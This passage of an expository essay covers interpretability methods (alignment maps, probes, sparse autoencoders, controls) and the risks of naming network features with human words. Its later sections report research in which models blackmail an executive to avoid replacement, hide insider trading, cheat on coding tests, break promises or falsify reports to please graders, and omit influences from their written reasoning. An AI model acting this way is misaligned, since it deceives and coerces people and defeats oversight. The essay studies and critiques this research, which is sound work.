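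Linear maps can miss variables that a network uses. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store each symbol as a direction and its position as a size, so no rotation separates the two. Linear maps can also find variables that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps link causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, about grammatical agreement, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Linear maps are less flexible, but using them doesn't rule out either error.

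Another remedy is to accept a more complex map only if it improves the agreement enough to justify the added complexity. Researchers met this problem earlier with *probes*, small programs trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful probe can memorise the right labels. One check is to train the same probe on random labels. If it scored 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, most of its success could be memorisation. Researchers have used the same check on alignment maps. It gives them a baseline, but nobody has found a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map.

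A stricter requirement is that the map should work on inputs unlike those used to find it. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but agreement was low when the sentences used only new names. We would expect this if the maps had memorised facts about particular names, because those facts would not apply to new ones.

Geiger and colleagues base their reply to the theorem on this requirement. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever *some* reversible map makes the two agree, because a researcher can use the map to control the network. But they deny that every such implementation is explanatory, because an explanation should help predict what the network will do in new circumstances. If a child solves the two-pairs task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, she should also solve it with arrows pointing up and down,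 provided she can tell the arrows apart. A map built only for shapes and faces gives no reason to expect a network to do the same.

This seems right about explanation, though it is odd to say that a network implements every algorithm for its task. Geiger and colleagues also understate how worrying the theorem is in practice. They stress that Sutter and colleagues found the maps hard to train, but that was true only of one algorithm for the two-pairs task, where agreement stayed near 50%, and not of the other two or of the language models.

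New inputs alone are also not enough. Adding a third kind of object separates the two algorithms for the two-pairs task. For a circle and a square followed by a circle and a star, the correct answer is "yes", because neither pair matches, but comparing first with third and second with fourth gives "no". But the school method of addition and the parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku are both meant to give the correct sum for every pair of numbers. To tell such methods apart, the map must also predict the results of swaps on new inputs.

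McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) report an encouraging case in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, which examines how networks keep track of order. Their formula multiplies the numbers for each item by numbers for its position, then adds the results. Without the position numbers, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum. For instance, let A be 1 and C be 3, and let the first position be (1, 0) and the second (0, 1). Then CA becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), or (3, 1), while AC becomes (1, 3).

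McCoy and colleagues fitted a formula of this type to the activations of several small networks and seven language models. When they replaced the activations with the formula's values, the networks' behaviour hardly changed. The formula also predicted the effect of editing the activations. After they moved "clever" from the subject's position to the object's in the activations for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read about a clever lawyer. A formula fitted only to sentences in which "scientist" was not the subject still worked for sentences in which it was, which a lookup table could not do. This is good evidence about how the networks store order, but weaker evidence about the steps they carry out on what they have stored.

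### Several algorithms for one network

Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee that only one algorithm will fit the network. Suppose a network computes whether exactly one of two statements is true. It might check that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. Or it might check whether only the first is true and whether only the second is, and output "yes" if either check succeeds.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions like this one, and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several algorithms fitted the same network under interventions, and a single algorithm could fit different parts of it. Different connections were also important in different explanations.

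If two algorithms agree with a network on every swap anyone has tried, either may do equally well for controlling the network. But a researcher who wants to claim something about how the network works should look for a swap on which the algorithms disagree. This requires scoring at least one serious rival alongside the favoured algorithm, as Zhong and colleagues did with the clock and pizza formulas.

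### Controls where the answer is known

The random networks in Sutter and colleagues' experiments were a control, because nobody had trained them. The same control has also been informative for *sparse autoencoders*, a popular tool for finding features. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few of them. If the dictionary contains (2.0, −0.3) for "dogs" and (0.6, 1.8) for "jump", it can rewrite the activations (2.6, 1.5) as the sum of the two. But those activations also equal 2.6 × (1, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 1), so the arithmetic alone doesn't show that "dogs" and "jump" are the right parts.

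In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. A common way to grade features is to have a language model write a label for each and test how well the label predicts when the feature is active. Features from the random transformers scored about as well as features from trained ones.

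A random transformer still passes on information about its input, because each word starts with its own embedding and random arithmetic scrambles the embeddings without making them all alike. A feature that responds to one word is therefore easy to label, even in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues' result shows that high scores of this kind can't establish that a network learned its features. The features found in trained networks may still be meaningful.

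Méloux and colleagues extended the warning in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Of 8,064 small volumes in the scan, 16 appeared to respond. The threshold Bennett and colleagues used allows about one false alarm per thousand volumes, so they could expect around eight by chance, and none of the 16 survived a correction for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues argue that several standard ways of explaining networks, including some that use interventions, also produce plausible findings in random networks. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives.

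A method can pass a test on random networks and still misdescribe a working one, so it also helps to try it on a system that people fully understand. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience's methods this way in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed it as if it were a brain.

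In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in a simulated chip in turn, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of an injury. Disabling any of about 1,560 transistors stopped all three games they tested, and disabling any of about as many others stopped none. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game, but it would be a mistake to call one of them a Donkey Kong transistor. Each transistor does a small, general job, such as helping to add two numbers, that a particular game may happen to depend on. The experiment correctly showed which transistors mattered but gave almost no idea of what they did.

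Researchers can build similar tests for neural networks by writing an algorithm directly into the weights. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. From each algorithm they made 100 networks with different designs and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so it would have been hard to tell them apart by their answers.

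Sun and Toneva wanted to detect whether two networks share an algorithm without first working out what it is. Their measure is based on whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. It is close to 1 if the resemblance is about equal and close to 0 if the network is clearly more like its own variants. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and a sorting network compared with a counting network averaged only 0.01. These results gave them some reason to trust the measure on language models. On the task of naming who receives the cup, Pythia and GPT-2 models averaged 0.13 when compared with each other, far below the averages within each family. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

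### Questions to ask about a mechanism

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that research with probes between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations. They add that it remains important to consider what can be concluded from its presence. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw on the history of neuroscience to propose a series of questions that lead from finding information in activations to an account of a mechanism.

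Hu and colleagues first ask what kind of thing explains the behaviour, which could be a neuron, a feature, a circuit or the pattern across a whole population of neurons. They treat the choice as a hypothesis to test, because a researcher who has a tool for finding one of these tends to assume that it is the right one. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, scientists can still read information about a task from the population after excluding every neuron that responds selectively to it. A search for selective neurons could have missed this.

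If the information is present, a researcher still has to check whether the network uses it. Much of the human visual system carries information about what kind of object a person is looking at, but only some of that information predicts how the person will classify the object. In a network, the researcher can remove or change the information and see whether later activations and the output change as expected.

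Showing that a part makes a difference doesn't show what it does, as the supposed Donkey Kong transistor illustrates. Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops its song at once, yet after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so the loss of song doesn't show what the silenced region itself does. In language models, switching off a part can instead understate its contribution. When researchers switch off some of a model's attention components, later ones partly make up for the loss. To identify a part's role, a researcher has to say what operation it performs and predict which other quantities should change and which should stay the same.

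The next check is how the roles fit together. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, both halves of its brain show preparatory activity. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover in time for the movement. Either half can therefore maintain the plan, and the undisturbed half can restore the other. Silencing only one half would not have shown whether it recovered by itself or with help from the other.

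The last step is to check what stays the same in other networks or conditions. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points often find different features, though the larger spaces those features occupy are more reproducible. In some language models, the algorithm for a task has stayed much the same across training and model size while the components that carry it out have changed. After a result like this, the researcher may have to start again, because the neuron or feature that the study started with may not be what stays the same.

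Hu and colleagues set no fixed order for these questions, and a single study may answer only some of them. The answers also depend on the method of measurement. For example, the results of swapping activations can vary with how the second input differs from the first and with the score researchers use to compare outputs.

Some researchers hope to learn about the world by studying networks trained on scientific data. Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in such a network as only a hypothesis about the world, which needs independent evidence. Somebody could perfectly describe the mechanism of the transformers that predicted orbits by fitting ellipses, for example, and learn nothing about gravity.

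## Naming what is found in a network in human terms

A researcher who finds a direction in a network's activations has to name it, and she usually picks an ordinary word for something people do or feel. Suppose she picks "deception". She may have measured which inputs raise the activations along that direction and how the output changes when she alters them. People who deceive also know the truth, want someone else to believe otherwise, and often hide what they have done. Readers of the label will tend to assume all this about the network too, although nobody has tested it. In a correspondence table, the human deceiver would be the source and most of these properties would be neutral.

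### Programs called "understand"

Programmers were choosing names like this long before anyone could inspect a large network. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) described artificial intelligence as a field that had always been "on the border of respectability". He approved of its weird ideas, but according to Paine (2009), in a summary with the same title, he thought that the need to explore them, combined with hacker culture, had crippled the field's self-discipline.

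McDermott criticized the programmer who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND, or a data structure GOAL. In the passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, McDermott writes that such a programmer is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" and misleads himself most of all. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 does some part of what understanding involves. He also thought that the General Problem Solver, a famous early program, would have caused less needless excitement if it had been called the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

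Suppose a shop's program has a routine called UNDERSTAND, which looks for the word "refund" in a customer's message and, if it finds it, sends a returns form. Someone who had read the code but knew the routine only as G0034 would expect it to do just that. Someone who knew only the name UNDERSTAND would expect the form to go to a customer who writes "I'd like my money back", but not to one who writes "I don't want a refund, just a smaller size", and would be wrong in both cases.

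A neutral label is a good starting point, but people who rely on a network sometimes need more. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a doctor who has to decide whether to trust a language model's diagnosis. Telling her that the model only matches patterns doesn't help, because that is true whether the diagnosis is brilliant or absurd. She needs to know whether the patterns reflect the causes of the disease or only the way people write about it. Queloz and Beckmann argue that anyone who draws this distinction has brought back the concept of understanding under another name.

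They are probably right that the doctor needs the distinction, but she can test its parts separately. A person who can explain a disease can usually also predict its course and say what a treatment would change, so a good explanation is fair evidence of the other two abilities. Queloz and Beckmann warn that this inference is unreliable for language models, so each ability needs its own test.

A researcher can put McDermott's advice into practice in five steps:

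1. Give the finding a neutral label, such as D17, and record only what raises it and what happens when it changes.
2. List what the human word would add to that record.
3. Write the plainest description that also fits the record.
4. Look for an input or an intervention on which the word and the plainer description disagree. Write down both predictions before running the test.
5. Keep the human word only for the parts that pass, and say which parts failed.

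The table applies the second, third and fourth steps to some common names.

| Name | Plainer description | What the name adds | A case that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deception" feature | Active on text about lying | The model is itself producing a misleading statement | A lie in a text that never mentions lying |
| "Desperate" feature | Active on text about desperate people | A lasting state that changes what the model does | A change of subject, or an intervention |
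| "Reasoning" | Text before the answer that makes the answer more accurate | The answer depends on what the steps mean | Training on steps from a different problem |
| "Reward" | A number that scales changes to the weights | Something the trained network pursues | A grader and a developer who want different things |

### Features labelled "deception" and "desperate"

Some names are easy to test. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2015 and 2016 researchers found single neurons in text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Anyone can check a "bracket neuron" by adding and removing brackets. Psychological names are harder to test, because a text in which somebody lies usually also contains a good deal of discussion about lying.

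Results for "deception" depend on how researchers arrive at the label. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest replies by Llama 3.3 70B, then tested the probes in quite different situations, such as one where the model hid insider trading from its manager. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive replies. The researchers still thought this too weak to serve as a robust defence.

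In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), Caleb DeLeeuw and colleagues tested features that a language model had labelled automatically. They used a game that players can win by lying about their role. Features labelled "deception" were rarely active while the models lied. Steering with more than a hundred such features, which means adding a multiple of each feature's direction to the network's activations while it runs, did not stop the lying. A likely reason is that automatic labels are based on examples of text on which a feature is active. A feature that responds to stories about fraud will be labelled "deception" even if it has nothing to do with the model's own false statements.

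Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested emotion words more thoroughly in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. This gave them a direction for each word, from which they removed components that also varied in emotionally neutral text.

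The directions also responded in keeping with their labels when the documents were unlike the stories and when the prompts never named the emotion. "Desperate" responded to a message from someone who had been out of work for 18 months and had just received an eviction notice. A more demanding test changed only the dose in a prompt where a cheerful user says that he has taken some Tylenol, that his pain is gone and that he would like help getting more. When the dose went from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, activity along the "terrified" direction rose in the network's later layers. Activity would not have risen if the direction responded only to frightened language, because the user is not frightened.

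Because a network can contain information that it doesn't use, Sofroniew and colleagues also intervened on the network. In one scenario, an AI assistant reads in a company's emails that a new system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model tried to blackmail him in 22% of runs. A small push towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and a push away from "calm" raised it to 66%. Reversing either push lowered it to zero.

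These numbers are meaningful because not every disturbance of the network made blackmail more common. Pushes towards "happy" and towards "sad" both made it rarer. Pushes towards "angry" raised the rate at lower strengths but lowered it at high strengths, because the model then told the entire company about the affair and had nothing left to blackmail the executive with.

The labels also predicted the model's stated preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and gave each activity a score like a chess rating. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Steering the model towards "blissful" while it read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering it towards "hostile" lowered the score by 303.

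One part of the human meaning did not carry over to the directions. A desperate person usually stays desperate when the conversation turns to the weather, but the directions tracked whatever emotion was relevant to the current phrase, including other people's. Sofroniew and colleagues then trained a separate probe to find a speaker's lasting emotion, using dialogues in which the speaker sometimes hid it or talked about something else. On dialogues held out of training, the probe identified the correct emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content.

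Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that the probe had probably picked up quirks of the dialogues, although many researchers would have published it as a "mood detector" on the strength of the first result. They don't rule out a lasting state, since a transformer could look back at earlier text and recover a speaker's emotion when needed. They call what they did find "functional emotions" and say it does not imply subjective experience. That is a reasonable use of the fifth step, although readers who see only the word "desperate" will not know about this restriction.

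A label can also make several things look like one. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which researchers found a direction for "evil" in language models and could use it to make the models behave accordingly. The direction was composed of narrower features, for things such as psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. Many manipulative people never insult anyone, so before treating "evil" as a single trait of the network, a researcher should check whether these features normally increase and decrease together, or do so only because she is adding them all at once.

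### Text called "reasoning"

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and answer better as a result. People call these steps "reasoning" or a "chain of thought". When a person reasons, the conclusion depends on what the steps mean, so replacing them with steps about something else should ruin the conclusion.

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Kaya Stechly and colleagues trained small transformers to find routes through mazes. Each training example included a record of how a standard search algorithm, A\*, had explored the maze before finding the route. Because A\* has exact rules, a program could check every step the transformers wrote. Transformers trained on correct records often gave the right route after writing a record that broke the rules. Stechly and colleagues then trained others on records from different mazes. These transformers did about as well, and on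 some unfamiliar types of maze they did better.

The intermediate text helped these transformers even though it didn't mean what it appeared to mean. It may have helped only by giving them more steps of computation before they had to answer. The result doesn't automatically apply to large language models, which learn from ordinary language, where the steps usually bear on the conclusion. But it shows that better answers are not evidence that a model follows its written steps.

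For large models, researchers have mostly measured whether the written reasoning mentions something known to have influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Later in 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used hints that were too complicated to exploit without working through them in writing, and the models almost always wrote about them. Written reasoning therefore seems more informative when the model needs it to get the answer.

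More recent figures concern models' references to their graders, the programs that score their answers in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied two early versions of OpenAI's o3 on tests designed to bring out such behaviour. The written reasoning discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of runs, but the final action aimed at satisfying the grader in 39% to 42%. At least 7% of the runs must therefore have ended in such an action without any mention of the grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite a finding by Anthropic about the training of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled episodes, the activations showed signs of "grader awareness" although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. ("Grader awareness" is another label that needs testing.)

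None of these percentages has an obvious baseline. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) ask how often a model should be expected to fail to mention a hint by chance, given that researchers still dispute how a model's text relates to its computations. People also leave out many influences on their decisions, often without hiding anything.

Steering avoids part of this problem because the experimenter supplies the cause. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to write a program that adds up lists of numbers faster than is possible. Without steering, it cheated in 30% of runs by using a shortcut that happened to work on the test lists. When they steered it towards "desperate", it cheated every time, yet its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation. In the example they print, the text described the shortcut accurately but did little to explain why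 the model had become more likely to use it.

### "Reward" in a training formula

In reinforcement learning, a network tries something, a grader gives it a score called the reward, and a training program adjusts the weights. In a very simple case, the network chooses between actions A and B, and a single weight θ determines the probability p of choosing A:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

When the network chooses A, a standard training rule adds this amount to θ:

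step size × reward × (1 − p)

Suppose θ is 0, so that p is 50%, and the step size is 1. A reward of 1 raises θ to 0.5 and p to 62%. A reward of 2 raises θ to 1 and p to 73%. The number called "reward" appears only in the training program's formula and isn't an input to the network. The results would be the same if the programmer had called it the "update multiplier".

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. That computation may have nothing to do with reward, so it doesn't follow that a network trained with reward will want it. Højmark and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers rewarded a game-playing network for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the network learned to run to the right. When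 the researchers moved the coin, the network often ran past it.

Turner also pointed out that training can strengthen thoughts about reward only if such thoughts already occur and help to produce rewarded actions. The network in the coin game had no way to represent a grader. A large language model has read a great deal about graders, tests and reinforcement learning, so it could easily meet his condition. We then need experiments to find out whether it comes to pursue reward.

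Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research ran such an experiment. In most training, a model that does what its developers intend behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards. To tell them apart, the researchers had to make what developers intend and what the grader rewards conflict. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of programming and its users prefer another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the model follows the grader, the two copies should write code in opposite styles.

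Describing only one party's preference had not worked in an early trial. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The researchers also tried the method on three models, which they had trained to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It correctly identified the models trained to please graders and leadership. For the model trained to please users, it succeeded on simple tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the results leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues blame that model's training, which is plausible but also convenient for them, since it means the method was not at fault.

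They then applied the method to four versions of o3 saved during a single training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They compared odds instead of percentages, because a rate near 0 or 100% has little room to move. A rise from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by four, and so does a rise from 90% to about 97%. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their choices changed little when neither party was the grader. This counts against the simpler explanation that later versions absorb any document better.

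In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it could not finish its task without it. An early version broke the promise in 40% of runs after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. It did so in 24% of runs after reading that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. A late version broke the promise in 87% and 9% of runs, respectively. Results were similar in a second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

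The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so the 87% is not evidence that the documents caused dishonesty. The large change came from the documents that said the grader valued honesty.

The experiment gives good evidence that, in this training run, the model's behaviour came to depend more on information about its grader. It doesn't show that the model wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking broadly enough to include a model that pleases its grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. To tell the two motives apart, a researcher could test whether the model still tries to please the grader when the grader can no longer affect anything the model might be protecting, since a model that did so only as a means would have no reason to continue.

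The evidence for an upward trend also comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and the trend was weak or mixed on two of the four main sets. Models that other researchers trained to cheat on programming tests give some independent support. On one style of programming, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points for a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The plainer name "sensitivity to the grader" covers everything that Højmark and colleagues measured. "Reward-seeking" also suggests that the model would look for new ways to get reward, which they discuss as a risk but did not test here.

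### Human psychology as a source

The argument for using human psychology as a source starts from how language models learn. To predict what a person in a story will say next, a network must track what that person knows, wants and feels. Marks and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, propose that a model first learns to imitate many characters in this way, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They grant that ascribing goals or beliefs to the network itself may be a mistake. But it makes sense to ask what the Assistant wants, just as it does to ask what Hamlet wants.

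The best evidence Marks and colleagues offer is that their idea explains some surprising results. Researchers trained language models to answer ordinary requests with insecure computer code, and some of the models then expressed a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. In another experiment, a model trained to use outdated names for birds said that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of person would have written the training examples. Someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's programs may well be malicious, and the old bird names may well come from a person living in the nineteenth century.

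A plainer account would be that training on bad code makes all kinds of bad text more likely. The two accounts lead to different predictions when the user in the training data asks for insecure code. The code is the same, but someone who writes it on request is only being helpful. Models trained on this data did not become malicious in general. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

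One study found that a feature inside GPT-4o that strongly controlled the effect was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Another study found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction was present in models before their training as assistants, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

Other similarities are less informative. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the main dimension of their emotion directions correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. But they expect that a far simpler analysis of the emotion words would show much the same structure, so the correlation can't help us decide whether the network is organised like a person.

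Some behaviour doesn't look human at all. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to a network failing to portray a consistent character, much as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water might have a hero get it wrong. That may be true, but if every strange answer counts as a failed portrayal, hardly any answer could be evidence against the theory. Marks and colleagues also warn that researchers may find human-like features mainly because those are the ones current methods can read.

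Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, see a precedent in attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe, who had learned 132 signs of American Sign Language, saw a swan and signed "water bird". To her teachers this looked like a new compound word, but she may have signed "water" and then "bird" because both were in front of her. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had similar hopes for a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky, until he reviewed video recordings of Nim's lessons. He found that Nim's teachers had been prompting him without realising it, and that his longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeated a request for an orange.

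The apes' teachers, who were neither stupid nor dishonest, wanted a certain result, arranged situations in which it could appear, and had not decided in advance what would count as failure. Summerfield and colleagues find the same weaknesses in much research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue goals their developers don't want. In one study, researchers instructed a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. They called this strategic underperformance, but the result is equally consistent with the model following instructions. Another study found that models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations, and concluded that they "often know when they are being evaluated". Telling transcripts apart doesn't show that a model can recognize when it is being tested itself.

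Summerfield and colleagues ask for controls, counts and stated hypotheses, but they do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future systems. Some of the later work meets these requests. Højmark and colleagues compared opposite conditions, reported rates and tried their method on models whose training they knew. Sofroniew and colleagues compared several emotions at several strengths. But people wrote the blackmail scenario to make blackmail tempting, so the 22% rate is little evidence of how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, even if the rise to 72% is some evidence about the "desperate" direction.

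Both sides compare a language model to an actor, but they draw different conclusions. Summerfield and colleagues infer that we can learn little from a model's behaviour in one scenario about its behaviour elsewhere, because an actor who plays a gangster isn't violent at home. Marks and colleagues hold that an assistant plays nearly the same character all the time, so knowing the character should help to predict what it does in new situations. Researchers could test this by measuring a trait such as honesty in one setting, using it to predict the model's behaviour in very different ones, and checking whether those predictions are more accurate than ones based only on the model's instructions and how similar the settings are. The existing evidence is mixed. The late version of o3 responded to its grader's supposed views on honesty in both tasks, but its preference for the grader's programming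 style did not grow consistently across tasks.

Another good test would be to change the story but keep its structure. Summerfield and colleagues suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. If the model wavers between the desserts as often as it wavers between finishing a task and obeying an order to shut down, we don't need self-preservation to explain the behaviour. If it resists more when the order threatens the Assistant's existence, across many wordings, that would favour the psychological account. Raters who don't know which version they are reading should judge the results, a precaution the apes' teachers did not take.

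Even if human psychology predicts well, the model may have learned what people write about human minds, which does not always match how those minds work. Many people believe, for example, that hitting a punching bag gets rid of anger, but in experiments it has tended to make people angrier. A researcher could have a model continue stories in which an angry character hits a punching bag, and measure whether activity along the "angry" direction then falls or rises. If it usually falls, novels may be a better source than psychology textbooks for hypotheses about language models.
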